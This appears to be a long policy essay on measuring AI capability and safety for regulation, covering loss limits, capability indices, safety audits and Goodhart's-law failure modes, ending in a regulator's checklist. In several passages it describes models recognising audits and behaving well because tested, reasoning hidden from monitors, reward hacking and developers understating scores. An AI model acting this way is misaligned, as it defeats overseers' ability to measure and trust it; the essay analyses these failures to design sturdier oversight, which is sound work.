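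Losses are hard to compare across companies partly because companies divide text into tokens differently, as Manheim pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026). Suppose two models each give the word "chocolate" a 25 percent chance. One treats it as a single token and gets a loss of 1.39. The other splits it into "choco" and "late", gives each piece a 50 percent chance, and gets an average loss of 0.69 per token. The predictions are equally good, but the second model's loss is half the first's. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit that didn't adjust for this would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit.

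OpenAI staff replied that the figures were easy to adjust and that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal. A regulator could indeed adjust them simply, by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Manheim complained that a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why a rule is unfair to them. A regulator would also need to test every company on the same text, whereas OpenAI currently uses its own code and Anthropic its own data. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could build a shared dataset fairly easily.

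### What loss leaves out

Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and arguing against using loss as a limit. The main problem is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same. In this later stage of training, the model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that Kaplan used for four older OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

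| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3, which were more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A model that predicts text very well will be at least fairly capable, but a model with a worse loss might be more capable.

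The relation between loss and capability has also changed over time. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved greatly. In 2026, however, loss began falling four to ten times as fast, depending on how METR fits the trend, while two capability indices continued at their old pace, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). As a possible explanation, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which helps on tests but doesn't affect loss. Whatever the cause, a regulator's 2025 estimate of how much capability a given fall in loss would bring would have been wrong a year later.

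A lower loss doesn't always mean a better model, partly because loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose a model has to choose between two answers and always gives the right one a 51 percent chance. It is correct every time, with a loss of 0.67. A second model gives the right answer a 99 percent chance nine times out of ten and a 10 percent chance the other time. It is wrong on a tenth of the questions, but its loss is only 0.24. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) examines this trade-off and finds that the model with the lowest perplexity is not always the most accurate.

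A cap on loss could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used 19 downloadable models to estimate by how much. Among models with the same loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. The first rate is 52 percent of the second, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent, so a cap might at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply directly to the leading companies, because a cap would push them to work harder on everything it didn't cover.

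Kaplan thinks this shift could itself be dangerous. Developers would start from smaller pretrained models and use more reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing the task. Pachocki worries instead that better pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan acknowledges the evidence for this but expects the AI models that do the monitoring to improve too. So OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about which kind of progress is more dangerous as well as how to measure it, and choosing a unit can't resolve the disagreement about danger.

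### Making a model look worse

Under a limit on pretraining loss, a company gains by reporting a higher loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks it could do so by changing how it ends pretraining, adding a second training goal, or leaving a mismatch between its training data and the format of the test. The finished model could perform just as well after reinforcement learning. No customer pays for a good pretraining loss, so a bad one does the company almost no harm. The company could also end up with a higher loss without deliberately cheating, if it stopped working to lower it.

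Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every Z in the test text, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once. Subtler changes are harder to judge. A company may have a good reason to train a model to predict several tokens together, or to divide text in a new way, so an auditor might not be able to tell an innocent improvement from gaming.

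Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thinks companies could easily worsen their models' loss without much effect on the abilities they care about. Manheim agrees that doing this deliberately would be easy but thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think a limit on loss would be incomplete and gameable, but still better than nothing if a reasonable third party ran it. They expect people to notice the worst gaming and improve the rule. But they prefer other ways of slowing AI, because companies under the limit would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If someone stole those discoveries, or a company left the agreement, capability could jump. Their case for the limit depends on being able to revise it. This is harder with a tradable unit, because companies that had paid for permits under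 one definition would object when a regulator changed it.

### Scores for finished models

Kaplan would rather measure capability after all training is finished. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Two models can then get scores on the same scale even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models link the tests.

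These scores are fairly precise. In Epoch AI's public data, o3 scores 147.06, with a 90 percent interval from 145.34 to 148.51. Epoch estimates that the best models have been gaining 16.6 points a year, so an interval of about three points represents roughly two months of progress. That is precise enough to show that o3 was far ahead of GPT-4o, but it would be less helpful to a regulator deciding whether a model was just above or just below a limit.

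Anthropic's scores are on a separate scale. According to *Epoch AI*, an online page of notes about the organisation, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and adds hundreds of tests, most of them private. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the 149 that Kaplan gives for o3. The index also needs new, harder tests as models master the old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

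Kaplan argues that a company couldn't easily lower its score on such an index, because it would have to make its product worse or lie. This is persuasive for a model on sale, since customers would notice, but weaker for a model that a company only uses internally. The score also depends on the test conditions. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in the setups available to the public. A company under a limit could lower its own model's score by testing it with less time to reason or worse tools, without changing the model.

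For this reason Kaplan doesn't rely on the index alone. The proposal would add direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These come closer to measuring the danger both companies say they want to avoid, which is AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. But they would be harder to turn into tradable units, because slowing research elsewhere can't offset a model that evades its monitors.

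### Safety test scores

A safety test seems to measure safety more directly. A tester can ask a model to help with a crime and count how often it refuses, or give it a task where lying would help it succeed and see whether it lies. Anyone can compare the resulting scores, and a company could earn credits for improving its score.

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) gave each of many models a single capability score based on ordinary ability tests, then compared those scores with the models' results on safety tests. More capable models did better on many of the safety tests. A company could therefore present ordinary progress as progress in safety, which is the practice the title describes. The models in the study are now old, but a designer can still use its method to check whether scores on a test rise with general capability before attaching money to it.

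A designer could also give credit only for safety gains that capability doesn't explain. Suppose models that score 140 on capability typically score 70 on a safety test, and models that score 150 typically score 80. If a company replaces a typical model at 140 with one that scores 150 on capability and 83 on safety, its safety score rises by 13 points. Ten of those points are expected from the capability gain, so the company would earn credit for three. However, the company would now benefit from understating its capability. If it could get the new model rated at 145, the expected safety score would fall to 75 and the company would earn credit for eight points.

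Anthropic's recent results show how hard it can be to interpret such a test. Kaplan compared four models that had gone through the same later stages of training, using an automated audit in which a lower score means less misbehaviour. Scores fell as model size increased, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan takes this to mean that more capable pretrained models learn good behaviour more reliably. But Fable 5.2 also had the highest evaluation awareness (the ability to tell when it is being tested), so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the audit.

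Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and four models are too few to separate these explanations. The distinction matters a great deal for a credit. A company that trained a larger model would deserve its payment if larger models really behave better, but if they only recognise the test, the payment would go to the company whose model's score was least informative. Pachocki expects evaluation awareness to increase as loss falls further, and current auditing methods to get worse, so this problem will probably grow.

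### Estimated risk

Some people would skip these stand-ins and measure the danger itself. One proposal would cap the existential risk each company creates, meaning the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, at 1 percent a month. In principle this is the ideal unit, because it would put a stolen model, a failed safeguard and an AI system that escapes control on the same scale. Companies could even trade it, with a cautious developer selling part of its 1 percent to a reckless one.

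A small monthly risk adds up quickly. If a company has a 99 percent chance of getting through each month safely, its chance of getting through a year is 0.99^12, or about 89 percent, which leaves an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. If five companies were at the limit and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45 percent.

Gan's model of three competing labs helps show how strict the cap would be. If the 75 percent risk from racing is spread evenly over 18 months and three labs, each lab creates about 2.5 percent a month. The cap would cut that by more than half. But under the rule that serves the labs' joint interest, the total risk is 6 percent over 69 months, or about 0.03 percent a month for each lab, and the proposed cap is more than thirty times that rate.

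A monthly cap also does not account for how long the danger lasts. A company that stayed exactly at 1 percent for 69 months would have a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without ever breaking the rule. A total risk budget for the whole period of development would avoid this, since a company that used up its budget would have to stop.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows what a company's monthly risk is, or how much a given safety project reduces it. Gan has to assume how strongly safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, because there is no record of past catastrophes to estimate it from. The model also suggests that safety research has no fixed value in this unit. A fivefold increase in safety computing lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 points while the labs race, but by only two points under the common rule. Even a perfect measurement of its effect in one setting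 therefore wouldn't give the right number of credits in another.

An estimate is also very easy to change. Gan's 75 and 25 percent are both assumptions, and the language models Pinter consulted led to estimates as far apart as 0.1 and 83 percent a year. A company that had to buy permits for its estimated risk could look for an expert with a low estimate, and the regulator could not prove that expert wrong.

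### Harm that has already happened

Counting actual harm requires no forecasts. It works reasonably well when the harm is common and the victims know about it, such as when a chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. A regulator could charge for each case, much as a court does, and a company couldn't lower the charge by training its model for a test.

A company charged for each incident it reports could lower the charge by looking less carefully. Suppose one company reviews all its systems' actions and reports 40 incidents, while another reviews a tenth of them and reports five. The second company probably had more incidents, but it would pay an eighth as much. A fair unit would have to divide the number of incidents by the amount of checking, and an outsider would have to confirm how much checking each company did.

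Waiting for data doesn't work for catastrophes. A company with a 1 percent chance of causing one each month would have a 62 percent chance of going four years without one. To rule out a risk that high with 95 percent confidence, a regulator would need nearly 25 years (299 months) without a catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that the company's risk stays the same, but Anthropic released at least five new Claude models between April and November 2026.

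## Predicting how the measure will fail

Suppose a regulator runs an honesty audit that scores AI models from 0 to 100 across many situations where lying would help them. The average model scores 50, and a developer earns one credit for every point above that. Suppose researchers have also found that models with higher scores deceive people less in ordinary use, so the credit seems reasonable. Before anyone trades these credits, a designer can still predict much about how they will fail by examining the audit's errors and omissions and the ways developers could raise their scores.

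### One credit, four failures

Manheim and Garrabrant call their four mechanisms regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, and the honesty credit could suffer from all of them.

Regressional failure can happen without misconduct. A high score usually reflects both an honest model and a lucky draw of test situations, so the models that earn the most credits tend to be less honest than they look. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

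Extremal failure happens when scores leave the range that researchers have studied. If they studied models that scored between 30 and 70, they don't know what a 95 means. A straight line may fit the old data well and still be wrong outside that range. The relationship between score and safety may also change at the top, for example if only a model that recognises the audit can reach 95. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can handle.

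In a causal failure, someone changes the score, or one of its causes, in a way that breaks the score's link with honesty. Suppose that following instructions carefully makes models both more honest and better at the audit. If every developer trains this skill as far as it will go, all the models improve, but the remaining differences in score come from other things and no longer show which model is more honest. A developer could also raise its model's score by training it only on audit-style questions, which wouldn't change how the model behaves elsewhere.

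Adversarial failure comes from people with their own aims. The credit gives developers a reason to look for causes of high scores that the regulator never considered, such as a writing style that the graders like. Developers can also exploit the regulator's selection for other purposes. For example, a developer that wants to sell a persuasive chatbot could submit only models whose persuasiveness also impresses the graders, so that the regulator approves persuasive models when it approves the highest scorers.

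Each mechanism needs its own remedy. A longer audit reduces the effect of luck, but developers can still train on the audit questions. Keeping the questions secret makes that training harder without reducing the effect of luck.

### How much of a high score is luck

Let T be a model's true honesty, measured in audit points above or below the average, and let E be the audit's error. The score's distance from the average is then S = T + E. Assume that T and E are independent and normally distributed (bell curves), and that E averages zero.

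To find the expected honesty at a given score, look for a number k that makes the leftover, T − kS, unrelated to S. Because T and E are independent, the covariance of T with S is just the variance of T. The covariance of the leftover with S is therefore Var(T) − k(Var(T) + Var(E)), which equals zero when

k = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

Under these assumptions, zero covariance means the leftover is independent of S, so the leftover averages zero at every score and the expected honesty is kS. Here S is the distance of a model's score from the average, and k is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in honesty.

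If the standard deviation is 8 points for honesty and 6 for the error, the variances are 64 and 36, so k is 64 / (64 + 36) = 0.64. A model that scores 65 is, on average, only 9.6 points more honest than a typical model, but its developer gets 15 credits.

The gap widens when a regulator or a buyer picks the best of many developers.

| Number of developers | Expected score of the top scorer | Its expected true honesty |
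|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.4 | 59.8 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 66.0 |
| 1,000 | 82.4 | 70.7 |

The top scorer is more honest in a larger field, but its score also overstates its honesty by more, almost 12 points in a field of 1,000 compared with less than 6 in a field of 10.

The regulator could correct for this by issuing 0.64 credits per point. To estimate the share, k, it could test the same models twice with fresh questions, because under these assumptions k equals the correlation between the two sets of scores. However, a retest only detects errors that change between tests. If a model recognises the audit every time, the regulator will mistake the effect on its scores for honesty.

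Averaging four independent audits also helps, because it cuts the error variance from 36 to 9 and raises k to 0.88. The best of 10 developers would then have an expected honesty of 61.5 instead of 59.8, and its score would overstate its honesty by less than 2 points. But if a developer can take the audit ten times and report only the best result, its score rises by about 9 points with no change to the model.

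The audit gets worse at ranking the leaders even when the winner's honesty keeps rising. In this example, the correlation between score and honesty is 0.8 across all developers, about 0.48 among the top tenth, and about 0.38 among the top hundredth. It falls because the best scores are close together, while each model's true honesty is as uncertain as before. The same audit could therefore separate careful developers from careless ones and still be a poor guide to which leading company is safest.

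### Mild and severe cases

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give formal names to what can happen to the true goal as the score required for selection rises.

| Case | Link between score and goal among the top scorers | Expected value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The correlation stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero | Still rises to its maximum |
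| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The honesty audit is a benign case. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the benign result holds for normal distributions even when the error depends on the goal, provided the goal varies more than the error. If honesty (T) and error (E) have covariance c, each extra point of score predicts (Var(T) + c) / (Var(T) + Var(E) + 2c) points of honesty.

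The proviso matters for safety because dishonest models may be the best at gaming an honesty test. Suppose the two variances are the other way round, 36 for honesty and 64 for the error, and that c is −40, which means that less honest models tend to get much larger errors in their favour. The formula then gives −0.2, so each extra point of score predicts 0.2 points less honesty, and a regulator that picked the top scorers would tend to pick less honest models. If honesty varies more than the error, c cannot be negative enough to cause this reversal.

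Results can also be severe when the measure's error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Height has a light tail, so two people with an unusually large combined height are probably both tall. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if two people have a combined fortune of $10 billion, one is probably a billionaire and the other probably has an ordinary income. Similarly, if an audit's error is heavy-tailed, a very high score probably comes from an ordinary model and an enormous error.

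*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this. It assumes that the goal and the error are independent, that the goal has a finite average, and that the error has a heavy tail of a common kind, much heavier than the goal's. As the required score rises without limit, the expected value of the goal among models that pass returns to the average for all models. If the error's tail is instead very light, as with a normal distribution, and the goal has no upper limit, this expected value rises without limit. The light-tailed result also depends on independence. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the error is normal but affects only models within one standard deviation of average quality, so the highest scores come almost entirely from those middling models.

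Suppose 1,000 models take the honesty audit. It scores 990 of them accurately, but the other 10, which are no more or less honest than the rest, find a loophole that gives them 100 points. If the regulator approves the top 100 models, their average honesty is about 63. If it approves only the top 10, it gets exactly the models that found the loophole, and their average honesty is 50, the same as the average for all 1,000.

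*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how strict a cutoff on a measure can safely be. It assumes that the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the measure's error is independent of the goal and follows a power law, which is a heavy-tailed distribution. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, the paper suggests accepting at least the top 49 percent of candidates. At 0.99, it suggests accepting at least the top 14 percent. To pick the top 1 percent safely, a regulator would need a correlation of 0.99995. These are rough limits for an unfavourable case, but people who propose safety benchmarks would usually be pleased with a correlation of 0.9.

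In one simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, an algorithm recommends content to a user, and the measure underestimates how quickly the user gets hooked. The measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried 100,000 versions of the algorithm. The version with the best measured result, 61,099, had a true value of only 986, while the best true value available was 56,539.

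They also prove that, in a worst case, the goal can fall without limit even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. This happens when the error has its heaviest tail where the goal is lowest. In an audit, this would mean that the most dangerous models could have their safety overstated by the largest margins.

A lighter tail can make the expected goal fall faster as the required score rises. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong case, where bad outcomes come with large errors, the expected goal falls towards zero in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the required score and a larger b means a lighter tail. Doubling the required score cuts the expected goal to a quarter when b is 3 and to a sixteenth when b is 5.

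Developers often train a language model to earn a high score from a reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. Kwa and colleagues' main theorem is that a model can earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original, provided that the scores of the original's answers have a heavy tail and a finite average, and that each score depends only on the finished text. If one answer in 10,000 earned a million points through a loophole, the average would rise by 100 and the model would look almost unchanged. A rule that certified models must stay close to a version known to be safe would therefore not prevent this failure.

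Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. That is reassuring, but other researchers have still seen true quality fall during training against reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward models' errors depend on quality, so a designer should check for that dependence as well as for heavy tails.

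Capping the score prevents a single huge error from dominating the total. But if the harm has a heavy tail, a cap can hide the differences that matter most. A developer whose penalty stopped rising at 100 deaths would have no financial reason to prefer an accident that killed 100 people to one that killed a million.

### What happens to the things nobody pays for

So far the audit has measured the right thing with some error, but a credit can also leave out things that matter. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. They assume that the person's satisfaction, the robot's objective and the resources used all change continuously and increase with each attribute they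 depend on. If the robot's search settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower one slightly and use the freed resources to increase its objective.

Their example is a website that ranks content by advertising revenue and engagement but neglects content diversity and its community's well-being. The same arithmetic applies to a developer with four safety duties: honesty, refusing dangerous requests, protecting the model from theft, and monitoring it in use. Suppose total safety is the sum of the four levels, none can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 on each duty.

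Suppose credits reward only honesty and refusals. If the developer starts at 3 on each of these and 6 on each of the other two duties, total safety is 18. Moving some effort to the rewarded duties can raise the total to 20. But the developer earns more credits by continuing until honesty and refusals are both at 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The rewarded score has then more than doubled, from 6 to 14.1, while total safety has fallen from 18 to 14.1.

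A regulator could limit the damage by requiring a minimum level of each unrewarded duty. With a minimum of 4 for theft protection and monitoring, the developer would raise the other two to 5.8 each, and total safety would be 19.7. An inspector would only have to check whether each duty met the minimum, which is easier than scoring it precisely.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, that satisfaction can fall below any level. The result requires an unmentioned attribute that can fall far enough, and a condition called compactness. Roughly, compactness means that, for any chosen level of satisfaction, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that is either impossible or below that level.

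In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. Compactness doesn't guarantee harm, because a lower limit on the neglected attributes may stop their decline before it outweighs the gains. If the developer in the example had started at 1 on all four duties, the same credit would have raised total safety from 4 to 14.1. Compactness also excludes any view that limits how bad things can get, though a proxy can fail under such a view.

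Neth's Actual Balance condition holds when some attribute the proxy leaves out is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. When it holds, anyone who keeps maximising the proxy will eventually leave things worse than they were. In the four-duty example, a developer with no theft protection could reach a total of at most 17.3, by putting everything into the other three duties. That is less than the starting total of 18, so the condition holds and the credit will eventually do harm. It doesn't hold for the developer that starts at 4. A crude credit is therefore most likely to help an industry whose developers do almost nothing about safety, and most likely to harm one whose developers already do a reasonable amount of everything.

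Actual Balance predicts only where the process ends. Neth points out that these theorems describe the long run and don't show how soon the harm starts.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the objective repeatedly. At each step, a regulator would reward the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. Small steps are then sure to help if the developer doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for the regulator to keep up. Neth objects that the regulator would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and would then hardly need a proxy.

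Economists reached a similar conclusion about pay. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers who divide their effort between several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure. They assumed that effort on one task makes effort on another harder, and that workers will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. A bonus for the measured tasks then draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. If the employer needs both kinds of work, a weak bonus or a fixed salary can be better than a strong bonus. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects this research to AI, where designers also reward what they can measure and may get outcomes they didn't want.

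Suppose a developer has 50 people working on honesty and 50 on security, and its safety is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, so neither can replace the other. Its safety starts at 50. A small payment for honesty might lead it to hire some people and move a few others, giving 70 and 45, and safety would rise to 56. A large payment might produce 110 and 10, and safety would fall to 33 despite the 20 extra staff. The numbers are invented, but they show why a designer shouldn't assume that doubling the price of a credit doubles its benefit. The regulator could pay for security separately, or ask for a dedicated security team whose members can't earn honesty credits.

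### When nobody can game a measure

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a proxy can ever be completely safe to maximise. They call a proxy hackable if some policy, meaning a rule for how to act in each situation, scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true goal. It is unhackable if no such pair of policies exists, so raising the proxy can never lower the true value.

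In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 point for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it. The proxy sometimes gives no extra points for a better choice, but it never scores a worse choice higher. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

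The first proxy stops being safe if the robot can clean half a room. Cleaning half the attic scores half a point on the proxy and is worth half a point to the owner. Cleaning the whole kitchen scores nothing on the proxy but is worth a full point to the owner. The worse choice now scores higher on the proxy, although neither the owner's wishes nor the scoring has changed.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They assume that there are finitely many situations and actions, and that value adds up over time from what the system does in each situation. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, an unhackable proxy must either give all the policies the same score or rank them exactly as the true goal does. This holds even if policies with low proxy scores are ignored. No partial measure of safety can therefore be unhackable when developers are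 free to adjust a model's behaviour by small amounts.

A useful unhackable proxy does exist for a finite list of policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* required only that at least two policies behave differently, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this isn't quite enough. If you plot each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on a single line.

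This favours credits for a short list of fixed choices, such as three approved ways to secure a model, over credits for every point on a continuous scale. But the theorem proves only that a suitable proxy exists. To find one, a designer would have to know the true ranking of the choices. A developer that invented a fourth choice could also make the proxy hackable again.

A measure can also be hackable without ever being hacked. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because it treats a proxy that overlooks a highly valuable policy as no better than one that rewards a harmful policy. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters how the dishwashing score would rank a policy that did.

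A test run in a simulation can rank AI systems wrongly even if the scoring is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers a system that has the right goal but an inaccurate model of how the world responds to its actions. In large sets of policies, the simulation almost always ranks at least one pair in the wrong order, and there is no general guarantee against this even for a finite set. The risk is lower if the system plans only a limited distance ahead, and the paper derives a horizon within which a relaxed form of the problem cannot occur. An audit that tests AI agents on simulated company computers could therefore reward the wrong agent even if the graders judged every action correctly.

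### Stopping before the score peaks

If optimizing a proxy helps at first and does harm later, a regulator could try to stop before the harm begins. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why optimizing a proxy often raises the true value and then lowers it, and when to stop.

Karwowski and colleagues' explanation is geometric. A walker should go north-east but has been told to go as far north as possible. At first, walking north also makes progress to the north-east. Then the walker reaches a long fence that runs mostly west and slightly north. Each kilometre along the fence gains 0.38 kilometres to the north, so the walker keeps following it, but it also loses 0.38 kilometres of progress to the north-east. In the model, progress north represents the proxy and progress north-east represents the true value. A position on the map represents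 how often a system takes each action in each situation, and the fences represent the limits of what it can do. The more fences the system has reached, the less the proxy gains from each further change in behaviour, and the more likely the true value is to be falling.

This leads to a stopping rule for a regulator who knows that the true direction is within some angle of the measured one. The regulator should stop when the gain in the proxy per unit of change falls below the sine of that angle times the largest possible gain. For the walker, the angle is 45 degrees and its sine is 0.71. The walker should continue north, which gains one kilometre per kilometre walked, but stop at the fence, because following it gains only 0.38.

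The rule depends on there being a finite number of situations and actions and, above all, on the angle being large enough to include the true goal. If the regulator underestimates the angle, the rule may do no better than unlimited optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues also assume that the proxy's gains shrink as the system moves further. If the gains don't shrink, the rule still prevents a fall in the true value but may stop at the wrong point.

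Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks, with many pairs of true and proxy goals. The true value rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but the system lost on average between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule protects against every possible true goal within the angle, so it often stops when continuing would have helped. The walker, for example, would have been right to keep following the fence if the true destination had been to the north-west.

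A regulator could apply the same idea by capping the credits that one model can earn. A developer would then gain nothing by raising an honesty score from 75 to 95, a range where the audit may be least informative. Nobody can calculate the angle for a real safety measure, though Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from occasional expert judgments, which are too expensive to use all the time. Stopping early makes most sense where a mistake would do serious harm, as is often the case in AI safety.

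Neth considers a less mathematical version, in which people stop whenever they notice that things are getting worse. They can do this without measuring everything they care about, but they must be able to tell whether things are getting better or worse. That is hard when the damage appears years later, or when something else causes it.

### When the number replaces the aim

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has a different worry about metrics, which he calls value capture: people with rich and complicated values replace them with a simplified number. A researcher who wanted to understand something important may come to want citations instead. Neth reads Nguyen as objecting that the number distorts the values themselves.

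Neth agrees that value capture is often bad, and argues that this is because maximising the proxy eventually makes the outcome worse, judged by the original values. Distortion alone can't be the whole objection, since every metric leaves something out, and a metric can help people make decisions when the real aim is too complicated to measure. Using a metric may be fine if people don't try too hard to maximise it.

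The two views differ on cases where a credit works. Suppose developers earn honesty credits, their models become more honest, and their safety teams gradually stop asking what honesty is for and think only about the audit. On Neth's account, nothing has gone wrong unless results get worse. Someone who shares Nguyen's concern could reply that the teams have already lost something, because an outside body now decides what they care about.

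Even a regulator that cares only about results has reason to take Nguyen's worry seriously. Stopping when things get worse depends on people noticing that a model has become more dangerous while its score is rising. Safety teams that have come to equate safety with the score are less likely to notice this and have less reason to object. Value capture can therefore disable the main protection against the failure Neth describes.

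### A checklist for a proposed unit

If the only problem is that some models score well by luck, the regulator can issue fewer credits per point. But if the most dangerous models are also the best at fooling the test, no number of credits per point will correct for it, and the regulator should not sell the credits.

| Possible failure | Question to ask | What to do before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | How much do scores change on a retest? | Test the same models twice with fresh questions, and pay only for the share that repeats |
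| Unfamiliar range | Will credits reward scores that nobody has studied? | Compare high scorers with their behaviour in use, and stop paying above the highest score checked |
| Broken cause | Can a developer raise the score without changing the model's behaviour elsewhere? | Train a model on the test itself and see what else changes |
| Opponents | Who would profit from a false score, and what could they alter? | Pay outsiders to find ways to cheat |
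| Heavy tails | Are a few errors far larger than all the others? | Examine the highest scores by hand, and limit the credits per model |
| Errors linked to danger | Are unsafe models better at fooling the test? | Build some models that are unsafe on purpose and see how they score |
| Omitted duties | What could a developer cut to earn more credits? | Set a minimum for every duty that earns nothing |
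| Effort drawn away | Which unmeasured work uses the same staff and money? | Lower the price of the credit, or fund the other work separately |
| Too much freedom | Can developers adjust their behaviour by small amounts or invent new options? | Offer a few fixed choices, and check the ranking again when a new one appears |
| Inaccurate simulation | Would the same model rank first in real use? | Repeat part of the test under real conditions |
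| Value capture | Who would notice if the score rose while safety fell? | Let someone whose pay doesn't depend on the credits suspend the scheme |

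## Testing the measure against an optimising AI system

A regulator can find some of these failures before any money depends on the measure. It has an AI system raise the proposed score by any means the rules allow. Meanwhile, someone tracks a better measure hidden from the system, such as a long expert audit that would cost too much to repeat for every model on the market. If both measures rise, the cheap score is worth paying for. If the cheap score keeps rising after the better one has stopped, money spent on credits for the extra points would buy no added safety.

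Suppose the regulator tries this on its honesty audit, where the average model scores 50 on both the audit and the hidden measure. After 20 rounds of training, a model scores 60 on the audit and 57 on the hidden measure. After 100 rounds it scores 70 and 64, and after 500 rounds 90 and 61. The regulator might stop issuing credits for audit scores above 70. It might also issue only 0.7 credits per point, because the hidden score rose 14 points while the audit score rose 20 over the first 100 rounds. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI researchers measured the same kind of rise and fall in a hidden score in 2022.

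### Where true quality peaks

A reward model predicts how people would judge an answer, so the true measure of an answer is what people think of it. Asking people many thousands of times is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model instead and defined its scores as the truth. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons.

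They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a question, and only the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself so that its answers get higher proxy scores.

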